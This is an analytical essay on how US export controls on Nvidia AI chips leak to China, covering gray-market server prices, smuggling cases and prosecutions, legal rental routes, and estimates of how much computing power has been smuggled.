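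The study is better evidence of how evasion changes with the tax rate than of how much evasion there was. For the average product, China reported more imports than Hong Kong reported exports, apparently because Chinese customs counted some goods from Taiwan and elsewhere as coming from Hong Kong. If those errors were unrelated to the tax rate, they don't affect the comparison between highly taxed and lightly taxed products.

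In a model that the economist Shlomo Yitzhaki published in 1974, higher taxes reduce evasion, because the fine depends on the tax evaded and so rises with the tax rate. But a trader who reroutes goods also pays for freight, and sending a container through Vietnam costs the same whether the tariff is 10 percent or 50 percent. So even if fines rise in step with the tariff, a higher tariff makes the savings more likely to cover the freight.

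### What Nvidia servers cost in China

The gray-market price in China shows how the reward for smuggling has changed. There may have been no reward early in the controls. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* summarized a 2024 *Financial Times* report that found banned Nvidia chips were cheaper to access in Chinese data centers than in American ones. If that was generally true, the ban did not raise those customers' costs.

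By mid-2025, sellers were charging about 50 percent more than the US price for racks of the B200, the B300's predecessor, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*. The increases were much larger in 2026. Caijing collected Shenzhen quotes for B300 servers from April to October. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave a price of $2.8 million in early November. Later that month, Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported servers offered for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price.

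The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, the rate Caijing's conversions imply. The B300 premium is relative to a US price of $550,000, the midpoint of a range of roughly $500,000 to $600,000. The last column assumes $200,000 in handling costs and no punishment.

| Date | Quote | In dollars | Price premium | Chance of seizure at which smuggling stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (B200) | 50% above the US price | | 50% | |
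| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan | $0.8–1.0 million | 49–90% | 9–28% |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 307% | 67% |
| October 10, 2026 | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 361% | 70% |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | 409% | 73% |
| Late November and early December 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $3–3.4 million | 445–518% | 75–78% |

In April, smuggling a server was about as easy to deter as evading a tariff of 15 to 50 percent would be if the detour cost 5 percent. By autumn, a smuggler could lose two of every three servers and still break even.

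These figures are quotes, not confirmed sales. One broker in Caijing's article spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal. The closest he came was a seller who had one server in stock and would sell it only if the buyer also ordered about eight more for later delivery. Fang, relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, gives a black-market quote of $3 million but adds that resellers in Shenzhen said B300s had long been out of stock, so the quote may not reflect a price anyone paid.

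A purchase contract from early September gives a firmer and lower price. It set the price of a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan, including tax, for delivery in four to eight weeks. A fair comparison excludes China's 13 percent value-added tax on ordinary imports from Hong Kong, because a lawful buyer would have to pay it too. Without the tax, the price is about $1.36 million, a premium of 147 percent. In the same month, sellers with servers supposedly on hand were asking for a premium of around 300 percent.

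Buyers pay part of the difference for certainty, because a server ordered for later delivery may never reach them. Officials may seize it on the way, or the seller may get a better offer. The contract required a seller who resold the goods to someone else to return the money and pay a 30 percent penalty, but prices were rising so fast that this was too little to deter sellers. One broker described a seller who had agreed to deliver a server for 7 million yuan. By the time it arrived, servers were selling for 13 million. The seller could break the contract, pay the 2.1 million penalty, and still be 3.9 million better off. Courts are unlikely to help the buyer, since the goods reached China illegally. The same broker said most B300s available for immediate sale came from broken contracts like this.

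Smugglers and brokers carry some of these risks too, so handling probably costs more than freight and fees alone. A broker's fee can be small; one financier agreed to pay $5,000 per server. But brokers told Caijing about forged bank records, frozen transfers, and a middleman who disappeared with more than 8 million yuan meant for memory chips.

### The premium as a penalty

The price premium is both the smuggler's reward, before costs, and the extra amount the denied buyer pays because of the ban. A club cannot remove the reward without removing this part of the penalty, unless it stops the smuggling altogether. If smuggled servers sold in Shenzhen at the US price, nobody would have a reason to smuggle them, but buyers there would be no worse off than buyers in Texas.

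Evading the chip ban is therefore very different from evading a tariff. In the tariff example, the evader avoids a charge of 25 by paying 5 for the detour, so only a fifth of the penalty remains. The buyer of a smuggled server gets the chips but pays $2.45 million more than a lawful buyer would. Treating smuggled servers as having escaped the penalty would miss most of the ban's effect on their buyers.

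The tariff equivalent puts the surviving penalty on the same scale as a tariff. It is the tariff rate that would raise the buyer's price as much as the leaking ban does:

tariff equivalent = P / c − 1

A price of $3 million against a US price of $0.55 million is a premium of 445 percent. Across the range of late-November quotes and US prices, the premium runs from 400 to 580 percent. If the $3 million includes value-added tax, the premium is about 380 percent. It was 147 percent under the September contract and 50 percent in 2025. Even the lowest of these is far above the highest tariff in Nordhaus's model, which is 10 percent.

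The comparison makes the ban look more effective than it is, because the rates apply to very different amounts. An extra 445 percent on $1 billion worth of servers costs the outsider $4.45 billion, about the same as a 5 percent tariff on $100 billion of exports if the exporters bear it. The $3 million price is also what a buyer with no better option pays for one more server, so it is a poor guide to what China pays for computing in general. At the US rent of $7.19 per chip per hour, a company could rent eight B300s continuously for almost six years with $3 million. The server's lawful price would cover about 13 months. Only a buyer that cannot rent abroad, or that badly wants the chips on its own premises, has a reason to pay $3 million.

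The two penalties also differ in who gets the money. Club members collect the tariff, while the premium on a smuggled server goes to middlemen, who spend some of it on warehouses, false papers and detours needed only to get round the ban. This difference would matter to the members, but not to an outsider deciding whether to join the club.

### A ban that became a tax

If smugglers collect most of the premium, a government might prefer to sell the good and collect the money itself. Becker and colleagues make this argument about drugs. Suppose prohibition, enforced as strictly as is worth the expense, raises the price from c to P. The government could instead legalize the good and tax it at just under P − c. Legal sellers would then undercut illegal ones, buyers would consume about as much as before, and the tax would go to the treasury. The government would still have to be ready to punish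 untaxed sales as severely as it punished illegal sales under prohibition, but it would have far fewer people to punish.

For a B300 server at November's prices, the matching tax would be just under $2.45 million. The argument is weaker for chip controls because the threat of punishment has to reach sellers in other countries, where the United States has less power than a government has over drug dealers at home. The US government also cares who gets the chips as well as how many reach China, and a tax lets any buyer who can afford it have them, including a military laboratory.

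The United States did try a mild version of this with the 25 percent tariff it charged on H200s bound for approved Chinese buyers.

An approved buyer can now buy an H200 lawfully for 125 percent of the usual price, and won't pay a smuggler more than that. With handling costs of 5 percent, smuggling the chip to such a buyer stops being profitable when the chance of seizure reaches 16 percent, the same threshold as in the tariff example. The penalty also shrinks, because the buyer pays an extra 25 percent, whereas the gray market charged an extra 50 percent for newer chips in 2025 and several times that a year later.

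A tax limits the smuggler's price only if buyers who pay it can get as many chips as they want, and Chinese buyers never could. China itself restricted purchases, planning to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of Nvidia chips, according to Liu, in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia*. In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August. Each company's US license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Smaller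 companies, and anyone who wanted a B300, could still buy only on the gray market.

Sales then grew quickly but soon ended. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the third quarter of 2026. If the 25 percent charge applied to all of these sales, the US government would have received around $600 million. Nvidia's forecast for the coming period includes no licensed Hopper sales, and on November 17 its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia did this even though Washington had approved the sales, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) emphasizes.

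There are therefore no lawful sales of Nvidia's chips left for the charge to tax, and approved buyers no longer have a lawful price that limits what smugglers can ask of them. Resellers in Shenzhen who have run out of B300s are now steering customers toward H200s.

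## How AI chips reach buyers who are denied them

A Chinese company that wants more of Nvidia's chips can now either buy diverted chips or use chips that stay in another country. Court records and investigations describe diversion in some detail. Courts have had little reason to examine the use of chips abroad, because it mostly required no concealment until November 2026.

### The smuggling chain

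Companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Asus build Nvidia's chips into servers, and smugglers usually buy the whole server. The known cases follow a similar pattern. A broker finds customers in China. A front buyer, a company in a country that US rules allow manufacturers to supply, orders the servers and claims it will use them itself. The manufacturer ships them to the front buyer, and somebody then sends them on to China.

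The front buyer has to look like a company that needs a lot of computing power, because big orders attract attention. Epoch AI mentions a broker, William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia required its staff to inspect the installation on site. A cloud company is better cover than an appliance maker because it has an obvious reason to buy thousands of servers and normally rents them to customers the manufacturer never meets.

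Each step of the chain also takes the chips further from the laws that forbid the trade. Lying to a manufacturer about who will use a server can be a crime in both the United States and Singapore. US law forbids sending the server on to China without a license, but Malaysian law did not control such servers, at least in March 2025. According to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. A reseller in Shenzhen can therefore advertise the chips, while the front buyer must keep up the lie for as long as anyone might check.

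Chinese sellers range from small shops to large dealers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, many of which had a few dozen chips each month. A vendor told the *New York Times* about a single order for 2,000 chips. A much larger dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips between April and July 2025.

Epoch AI, which collected these reports, estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen and that the rest go straight to companies that organize their own smuggling. This estimate is a judgment, based partly on middlemen having been involved in every known diversion case. But known cases may overrepresent middlemen, because they have to find customers and so are easier for journalists to find than a company that smuggles only for itself.

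### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the US server manufacturer Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker, with conspiring to unlawfully divert Super Micro servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the allegations. Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of these in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

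If that is right, the front buyer was working with people inside the seller. Prosecutors say the group prepared false records to get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, whose job was to make sure the company followed export rules. The US government relies heavily on such staff because it can't investigate every foreign customer itself.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance staff counted 2,107 servers during an inspection in August 2025. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. In December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly moved serial-number labels onto some of the same dummies to prepare for a visit by the US Commerce Department. Sun then allegedly answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant at the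 buyer's law firm.

The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and the case is often summarized as if all of them were diverted. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. Prosecutors also allege, in a passage Epoch AI quotes, that "most" of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the total diverted was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

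Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to November 12 and says it requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

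The plea establishes only Sun's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang is living in Taiwan, out of their reach. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, may have diverted a comparable amount or nothing. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI, which takes these numbers from press reports, lists the other 50,000 as allegedly diverted. It also says Megaspeed does not appear to be the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case.

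The difference between the two counts does not show where the 50,000 chips went. Some might have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia's catalogue did not cover. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Three governments are investigating Megaspeed. The US Commerce Department started in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In Singapore, police and customs officers have been investigating possible false declarations since February 2025. A year later, they concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense. But they thought she had knowingly given inaccurate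 information to play down her role in the company, and they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore.

Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was working with customs to find out whether any chips that Megaspeed's local unit imported had since left the country. It also said it had never cleared the company, according to Reuters' *Malaysia says it is investigating if any chips linked to SpeedMatrix* (2026).

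On November 23, the US put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so sellers now need a license to send it any item covered by US export rules. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) says officials are likely to refuse one. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because it saw a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) says BIS did not claim any diversion had occurred, so the listing is a precaution and adds little to the evidence about the 50,000 chips.

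Megaspeed says it complies with US export rules and cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a full count of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). That count could settle a lot if outsiders can check it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has conceded to Congress that some of Nvidia's chips ended up in China. He says Nvidia didn't know, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told the company, according to Gioino's *Troubling and potentially telling* (2026).

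### The Singapore and Taiwan prosecutions

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over purchases of servers. The case has since grown to five people and six companies. Most of the charges concern the Aperia Group, whose officers allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the servers' end user. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to others. Epoch AI values Aperia's servers at about $250 million and Li's at about $140 million, and estimates that together they held around 15,600 H100s.

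In the newest charges, police allege that two other firms obtained 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300, or nearly three-quarters of Epoch AI's figure for Aperia.

The case could end in convictions even if no one shows that a chip reached China. The main charge is fraud by false representation, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and the alleged victims are the manufacturers. In the *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, the home affairs minister said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and might contain items under US export controls. But he also said that Singapore could not see what happened beyond its borders and had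 asked the US and Malaysia for information.

Li allegedly said his company would lease out the servers, so some may have stayed in a Malaysian data center and been rented to customers remotely. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says he allegedly helped build a network that supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers. If some of the servers did stay in Malaysia, Epoch AI's list counts them as diverted even though they were supplying rented computing, which US rules generally allowed at the time. Li could still have committed fraud by lying to get them.

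One of the Aperia defendants allegedly put about 38 million Singapore dollars of criminal proceeds into a house worth 55 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). This fits the Shenzhen brokers' complaint that the large profits go to transit companies outside China.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China, EconoTimes reports. At eight chips per server, that is nearly 600 of the chips for which Shenzhen dealers were quoting the highest prices. The number is small compared with the Super Micro figures, but it is unusually specific. The case also matters because Taiwan was one of the AI Diffusion Rule's 18 favored partners. The Super Micro servers allegedly passed through Taiwan too.

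### Smaller cases and what courts have established

Other US cases involve a range of front buyers and disguises. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a supposed real estate company, bought chips for China and never completed a property deal. In a Houston case, workers at a US warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a brand that did not exist. Prosecutors in Los Angeles describe shipments with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore, destinations that did not require a license at the time. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers from a California company to China through Thailand, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026). The smallest case on Epoch AI's list involves a college student with six chips.

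By mid-November 2026, the US government had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement summarized by Evertiq. EconoTimes covers five prosecutions with 14 defendants, which led to guilty pleas and judgments, but also to a decision to exclude key evidence in one case.

Smuggling through front buyers clearly happens, but the amounts are much less certain. The evidence goes beyond allegations for only some of the chips in these cases. Besides Sun's plea, there is a plea deal in a case involving a company called Hao Global. Based on that deal, Epoch AI believes that 1,776 H100s reached China. Super Micro and Megaspeed, the two largest entries on Epoch AI's list, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on it, and no court has ruled on how many chips either company sent to China.

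### Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Hong Kong

Southeast Asia is by far the best-documented transit region. US prosecutors say the front buyer in the Super Micro case was there, Singapore says the Aperia and Li servers went to Malaysia, and the three people charged in March allegedly planned to ship through Thailand.

Trade statistics also suggest that servers reach China through other countries. *No Red Flags* (2026), by Nanos, Patel and Sherman of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, finds that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Fisman and Wei made a similar comparison between Hong Kong's and China's records, but this gap has a different explanation. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China is therefore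 an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and an import from Taiwan in China's.

Ordinary servers, which need no license, can take the same route, so that gap alone is not evidence of smuggling. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. The argument is good, since a B300 server costs about $550,000 and including ordinary servers would lower the average. The statistics still can't show which chips were inside, or whether a particular seller had a license.

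They do suggest that somebody declared these servers to Chinese customs at roughly their real value. An importer who evades a tariff has to deceive customs officers in the destination country. Under a denial penalty, the destination country wants the chips, so smugglers may not need to hide them on arrival.

None of the cases above involves a Gulf state, though American officials have worried that Gulf companies with Chinese ties might pass on chips or let Chinese partners use them. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the Gulf leaks less, because investigators find more where they look more. But the export rules give one reason to expect less leakage there. Since late 2023, sellers have needed a US license to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, while sales to most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed none. A front buyer in the Gulf would therefore have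 had to fool the US government as well as the manufacturer.

That difference is now shrinking. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026, that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would also need licenses, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Brazil's inclusion suggests that officials were anticipating where smugglers might go next, or had information they have not published.

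Hong Kong plays a different role because it is itself a denied destination. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the US license requirement covers exports and re-exports to Hong Kong as well as to mainland China. A front buyer there would be little use to a smuggler, since anyone who ships a controlled server from Malaysia to Hong Kong without a license has already broken US law. The city may still be the last stop before the mainland. The September 2026 contract for a B300 server includes a tax on ordinary imports from Hong Kong, which suggests that some servers arrive that way, though a contract doesn't prove that anyone delivered them.

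The United States may be a transit country too. Nanos and colleagues believe that more restricted chips reach China from there than from anywhere else, but they publish no figures for this. If they are right, requiring licenses for five more countries will not cover the largest source.

### Routes that need no smuggling

Chinese companies have also obtained computing power abroad without breaking US law. The rules on this have changed twice:

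| Route | Status under US rules |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips | Often lawful without a license until November 17, 2023 |
| A Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data center | Generally lawful until November 19, 2026; small rentals still are |
| A Chinese company builds a data center in the United States and uses it from China | Still lawful in early December 2026 |

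Under the 2022 controls, a Chinese company could often have chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. When BIS extended the license requirement to companies with Chinese parents, it became harder for sellers to tell whether a sale needed a license. They could read the delivery address on the order, but finding the buyer's real owner might mean tracing ownership through several shell companies.

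Chinese customers could rent remote access to chips instead of buying them. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described this as generally permitted, provided that the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. The November license rule then restricted all but small rentals.

The American route looks like the strangest omission. As Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company may build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Export controls apply when a chip leaves the country, and the November rule deals with data centers elsewhere. This may be less serious than it sounds, because American officials can inspect a building in Texas, or order its owner to switch off the chips, far more easily than they can in Malaysia. But while the data center runs, its Chinese owner gets the computing power that the controls were meant to deny.

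Moving a factory to Vietnam to escape a tariff costs China more than renting chips abroad does. In the earlier example of a $100 product, China lost the $30 that went to Vietnamese workers and suppliers. A Chinese AI company that rents chips in Malaysia keeps its engineers at home and, because the market is open, probably pays about what any other customer pays. It gives up some control, and a military laboratory would be unlikely to send secret work there. Until November 2026, though, an ordinary company that rented abroad bore only a small penalty.

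Renting chips is also quicker to start than building a factory, and easier to stop. Within about two weeks of the new rule, data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects, according to Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro had reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. A government that raised its tariff on Vietnamese goods could similarly strand a factory, but the tariff would affect every Vietnamese exporter, including those with no connection to China.

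US officials have closed lawful routes around the chip restrictions by adding new tests. The restrictions first depended on where the chips were going, then also on who owned the buyer, and later also on which customer used the chips. Officials have not added similar tests to the tariffs on Chinese goods, so a Chinese-owned factory in Vietnam can still lawfully avoid those tariffs if it does enough real work on the goods.

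## How much computing power has leaked

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from the part that has been discovered. Outside China, they can add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe were diverted, then allow for undetected smuggling. They can also count the dealers inside China and multiply by what each one sells. Epoch AI used both methods in April 2026 and combined the results. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and it is 90 percent confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

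### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI lists 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips. Many of these are newer and faster than the H100, so the total is equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of those and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, which leaves about 30,000 for the other ten.

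That sum could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be far too low, because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. If A is the alleged total, r the share of it that is accurate, and d the detection rate (the share of the illegal flow that authorities or journalists discover), then a simple estimate is

total = A × r / d

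Epoch AI's median values of 80 percent for r and about 25 percent for d would give a total of roughly 900,000. Its published median for this half of the study is lower, at 530,000, mainly because it discounts the two biggest cases separately, since perhaps only half of the Super Micro servers and none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Taking the midpoint for each case reduces the alleged total from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the estimate to about 610,000. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total.

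The detection rate matters much more than these discounts:

| Detection rate | Estimate from the full list, in H100-equivalents | Estimate after discounting the two biggest cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The last column is close to Epoch AI's published range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of the uncertainty is therefore about how much smuggling stays hidden, which can't be determined from the cases alone.

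Epoch AI based its 25 percent detection rate partly on estimates for other crimes, about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than many illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but there are reasons to expect a lower rate. CNAS points out that a single US export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Cases also take time to become public, so investigators may still uncover a lot of the smuggling from 2025.

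A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate very sensitive to each new case. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the Super Micro case adds about 340,000 H100-equivalents to the total, more than twice what prosecutors allege, because that rate implies three missed chips for each one found. But a big discovery is also evidence that investigators find a larger share of smuggled chips than people thought. Someone who already believed that 600,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled could keep that estimate after reading the indictment and raise only their estimate of the share detected.

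### Counting the dealers

Epoch AI took most of its method for the Chinese side of the market from CNAS, which estimated smuggling in 2024. Reporters had counted around 70 sellers online. CNAS assumed the true number was between 38 and 150, since some shops might belong to the same dealer or have nothing to sell, while others might not advertise. It assumed each seller moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

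The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added chips that companies smuggle for themselves, which brings the 2024 total to about 144,000 if dealers handle 82 percent of the trade. For 2025, it widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because there was less reporting, and allowed for much bigger dealers during the months when the US was blocking the H20. Its median estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

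The estimate's weak point is the volume per seller. The bottom of the assumed range, about 200 chips a year, is the average that CNAS found in news reports. If all 70 sellers had moved only that many, the total for 2024 would have been 14,000 chips. CNAS's estimate was much higher because reporters had also documented single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A few large dealers do seem to account for most of the trade, but nobody knows how many there are.

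CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned servers and cards. Sellers who gave their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies a total of around 100,000 chips. CNAS warns that some listings may be fake and that the biggest deals probably never appear online. Two brokers could also be advertising the same servers. The brokers who offered B300s in Shenzhen in 2026 often had none in stock.

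### Combining the two methods

Epoch AI gave more weight to the case-based estimate, with a median of 530,000, than to the dealer-based estimate, with a median of 700,000. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the dealer-based one because Epoch AI averaged random draws from two lopsided distributions.

Suppose each method is equally likely to give 200, 500 or 1,400, so its median is 500. Averaging one independent draw from each gives nine equally likely results: 200, 350, 350, 500, 800, 800, 950, 950 and 1,400. Their median is 800. The highest and lowest results each come up one time in nine instead of one in three, so the range also looks narrower.

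The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Their most important inputs, the detection rate and the sales per dealer, are different. But five of the smaller cases appear in the data for both methods. Some of the Super Micro servers may too, because the *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips on sale in China during the same months, many of them in Super Micro machines. Without the averaging, a fair range would be roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

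### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled one route through small dealers and a second through real cloud companies in Southeast Asia, which each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and send at least 40 percent of them to China. It gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using both routes in 2024. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, it is an example of the second route, and the Super Micro case also involves very large orders placed directly with a server maker. The second route, which CNAS thought less likely, may therefore have supplied a large share of the smuggled chips by 2025.

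*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published soon after the Super Micro indictment, takes its estimate for 2024 directly from CNAS and adds a simulation for 2025.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140,000 chips | 140,000 H100-equivalents, from CNAS | 169,000 chips, or 159,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2025 | | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100-equivalents |
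| Total through 2025 | | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk adopts the CNAS median, and Epoch AI uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and volumes. If those ranges are wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also rely on the Super Micro indictment and the *Financial Times* report. The indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000.

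The estimates differ mostly because they make different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as an H100-equivalent. CNAS assumed that about a third of them were older A100s, and Epoch AI converts the same number of chips to only 103,000 H100-equivalents. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half of the smuggled chips were from the newer Blackwell family, which includes the B200 and B300, so its estimate of smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the number of chips rose by only two-thirds.

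Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on cases or dealers. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro and Aperia cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy between 130,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents.

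If those were all smuggled AI chips, Malaysia alone would account for roughly half of the 290,000 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Because the known cases also involve several other countries, the lowest estimates would then be harder to believe. But such gaps can have innocent causes, like the misrecorded origins in the Chinese customs data that Fisman and Wei used.

### A third of China's computing power, or 3 percent of the world's

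The 660,000 H100-equivalents amount to about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compares this amount to what xAI, the American AI company, had at the time.

Smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's computing power, by the median estimate. China had obtained a little over 1.1 million H100-equivalents by buying chips lawfully and making its own, and the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.8 million. Smuggling's share is about a fifth under the low estimate and more than half under the high one.

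That is a share of China's supply, not of the sales the ban was meant to stop. Without controls, Chinese companies would surely have bought many more than 660,000 H100-equivalents, so the ban probably stopped most of those sales.

Smuggled chips' share of supply also depends on what the chips are used for. H100-equivalents measure raw calculating speed, which matters most for training models. By that measure, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought lawfully equal only about 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. CNAS accordingly estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 but only 6 percent of its capacity for running models.

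Smuggled chips may also be worth less to their owners than the same chips bought legally, because Nvidia won't service them. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair a large cluster.

### Rented chips and Huawei's foreign-made parts

These smuggling estimates leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be a bigger leak. ChinaTalk estimates it at about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than China gets from any other single source, including its own chipmakers. The estimate adds up data centers that Chinese companies are known or believed to use, including a large cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. It then applies a multiplier to account for data centers nobody has found, which has the same weakness as a guessed detection rate.

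*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is far above anything reporters have found, and the lower limit is more likely, according to the post.

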